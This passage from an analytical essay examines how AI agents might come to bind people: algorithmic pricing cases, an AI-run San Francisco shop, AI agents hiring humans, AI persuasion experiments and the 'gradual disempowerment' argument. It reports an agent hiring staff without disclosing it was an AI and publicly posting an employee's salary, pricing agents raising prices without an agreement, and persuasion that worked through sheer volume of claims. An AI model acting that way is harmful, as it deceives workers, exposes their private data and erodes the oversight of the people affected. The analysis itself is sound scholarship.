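As in the SCHUFA example, a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that the recommendations bound anyone. The allegations about overrides are more relevant. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the guests alleged that staff needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, that they were supposed to use it only in "extreme circumstances", and that each hotel received a score for how often it did so. If so, an employee who wanted to fill empty rooms by charging less faced a rule, although the company could still have cancelled its subscription. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

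In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels that used the same supplier's software. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* attributes the different outcomes mainly to what the guests alleged. The Las Vegas guests had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels' use of the same program was not enough to suggest an agreement.

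Regulators have also focused on shared data. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. In January 2025, it added Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager, and five other managers to the suit. A proposed judgment would prohibit Willow Bridge from using tools that base recommendations on other companies' confidential data, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. New Jersey passed a law on algorithmic rent-setting in 2026, but in New York a federal court blocked part of a similar law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

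These measures may not cover the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which did not share a supplier's database and saw only prices that any customer could see. If two real hotels used such agents, their guests could pay just as much extra, but the guests would struggle to prove that the hotels had an agreement. The agents' pricing pattern could then bind sellers in practice without being illegal, although the same pattern would be illegal if the sellers had agreed to it.

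### Working for an AI manager

Employees are used to following rules that other people make, so an agent can easily acquire authority in a workplace. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders signed a three-year lease and gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people without telling them at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI.

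Luna also wrote an attendance policy. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna lost track of the policy and for months gave only warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

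For most of that time the attendance policy was a rule on paper, in Ostrom's sense. The worker was dismissed under it only after Andon Labs intervened. The company formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and says it would stop an illegal or unethical decision. A worker who wanted to challenge the dismissal would therefore have to complain to Andon Labs or sue it.

The agent, Luna, still had influence over its staff. It decided whom to hire and approved time off, and its recommendation led to someone's dismissal. But its staff described it as not very strict. One called it "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when that meant closing the shop. It had also posted an employee's salary in a public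 channel, and the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing its creator.

Luna is one agent, so the shop is not an example of a group of agents making rules for staff. Even if five agents had voted on the attendance policy, the worker's position would have been the same, because Andon Labs would still have been the employer.

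### Agents that hire people for single tasks

The person behind a job can be much harder to identify on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. An agent can search the site for workers by skill, location and price, then book one. The site holds the payment until the worker finishes, as *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains. Early offers included $100 for holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

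People can post tasks too, and most tasks seem to come from them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The requester was labelled as human in 676 listings, as an agent or bot in 72, and unclearly in 31. These labels come from users or the sites, so they can't show who designed or supervised a task. Someone might write a task and have an agent post it, or an agent might post under its owner's account.

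The market has many more workers than agents. According to The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents soon after its launch, or about 1,000 workers per agent. By December, the site advertised over 787,000 profiles, though registering a profile doesn't mean that someone found work. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the site's success as symbolic.

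YeckehZaare counted what listings required workers to do or prove. Nearly half required something in the physical world, 37.1% required photographs and 30.9% required proof of identity. Of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those with a human label. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the difference is tentative and needs further research.

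These conditions barely bind someone who is only browsing, because she can ignore the listing. They bind her more once she has spent an afternoon on the task and the site is holding her $20. If the requester then asks for another photograph, refusing could cost her the whole payment. She could in principle sue the person who used the agent, since contract law generally attributes an agent's commitments to its user, but she would have to find that person and spend far more than $20.

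A rule shared by many agents would have more power over workers than one agent's rule. Suppose 500 agents agreed not to hire anyone who had refused to share their location. A worker who refused one agent would lose access to work from all 500. If she earned most of her income from them, she would probably share her location, and the rule would bind her in practice. I know of no evidence that agents have agreed on such a rule, and so few agents hire people that workers would lose little by ignoring it.

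### Persuading people to adopt a rule

Agents might also get people to follow a rule by arguing for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments that included 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

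Ordinary people recruited online raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, raised it by 8.3 points. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

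Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants in the first three studies again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months after the donation study. The participants had volunteered for paid studies in which they chatted with strangers. In ordinary life, people are harder to reach and may not spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word replies.

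Even a temporary change of mind could matter to the town's booking system. If 500 people follow the agents' standard, another 46 would make it more valuable than the phone. If agents persuaded those 46 people to try it for a month, the new users would then have a practical reason to stay and would not need further persuasion. This follows from the model, but the persuasion experiments did not test it. They also did not show agents promoting their own rules, since the researchers chose what the AI argued for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying persuasive systems could gain power by deciding which positions those systems will defend.

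### The gradual disempowerment argument

The booking standard costs each person €2 a month. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a similar process could cost people most of their influence over society, even if no group of AI systems planned it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
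2. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can, for instance, spend the money on influencing laws.
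6. If these systems all move away from what people want, people could lose the ability to direct resources or influence events, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

One objection to the starting point is that markets and governments have often treated people terribly. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but reply that even brutal systems have depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

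The economic part of the second step has some support. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. But states also spend heavily on pensioners and children, who do little paid work, so dependence on labour cannot be the only reason governments look after people. Voting, affection and law matter too. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The experience of oil-rich states suggests that this danger is real but not inevitable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it already had strong democratic institutions.

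The third step depends on competition. A company that makes people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, much like the boats that turned back for the whales in Bariach and Law's example. A regulator can weaken this pressure by requiring the same checks of every company, as regulators do with food safety. This is harder to do across countries, because each may fear falling behind.

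*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, shared by this and similar scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. The objection is serious because AI progress depends on society. If workers lost their wages before they had another source of income, they would buy less, and companies might have less money to develop the next generation of AI. Unrest could also disrupt the supply of chips and power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI-run businesses might buy from one another, but they would then have to explain how that economy survives the transition.

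The last step seems the weakest. It requires people to lose their influence over markets, laws and culture at about the same time and be unable to regain any of it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. The earlier steps could lead to this outcome without anyone going hungry, but people would still have less say over the rules they live under. Neither outcome has happened, so the evidence so far can only show whether the individual mechanisms are plausible.

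### Whether people can withdraw recognition

If institutions depend on acceptance, as Searle holds, people should be able to end any of the agents' rules in this section by ceasing to accept it. People can do this as a group but not individually. In the town, a follower who stops recognising the agents' standard still can't get the plumber to answer the phone.

How many people have to leave together depends on whether they will accept a temporary loss. Of the town's 900 followers, 355 would have to return to the phone to make it the more valuable system. They would get only €5.46 a month at first, instead of €9, but others would then have a reason to join them. If followers refuse to accept a temporary loss, 651 would have to return at the same time.

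Organisers could use a conditional pledge, in which each follower promises to return on a set date if at least 650 others promise the same. Nobody would have to go first, and supporters would lose almost nothing if the campaign failed. The organisers would still need a way to reach people, and the signatories would have to trust one another to keep the promise. A large employer or trade union could help by bringing in hundreds of people at a time.

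A government can set the date for a collective change itself, as Sweden's did when the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. No driver could safely have made that change alone. Swedes had voted against it by a large majority in 1955, which shows that whoever organises a collective change may not be doing what most people want.

The company that hosts the agents' standard could also switch it off. If the phone system still works, this would solve the town's problem, because everyone would return to it at once and get €12. But the company may earn fees from the 900 followers and not want to lose them.

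People also have less reason to return to the phone if it becomes less useful. Suppose businesses dismiss their receptionists and lose their phone lists, so that the phone is worth only $8(1-x)$. Even if everyone returned, each person would get €8 a month, less than the €9 that followers get now. People could still withdraw recognition, but most of them would be worse off until businesses had rehired receptionists and rebuilt their phone lists.

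The town could guard against this by paying some people to keep using the phone. Compensating the 100 remaining phone users for the €7.80 they each miss out on would cost €780 a month. If everyone later returned to a working phone system, the town would gain €3,780 a month in total, about as much as five months of payments. Whether the payments are worthwhile depends on how likely the town is to want to return to phones.
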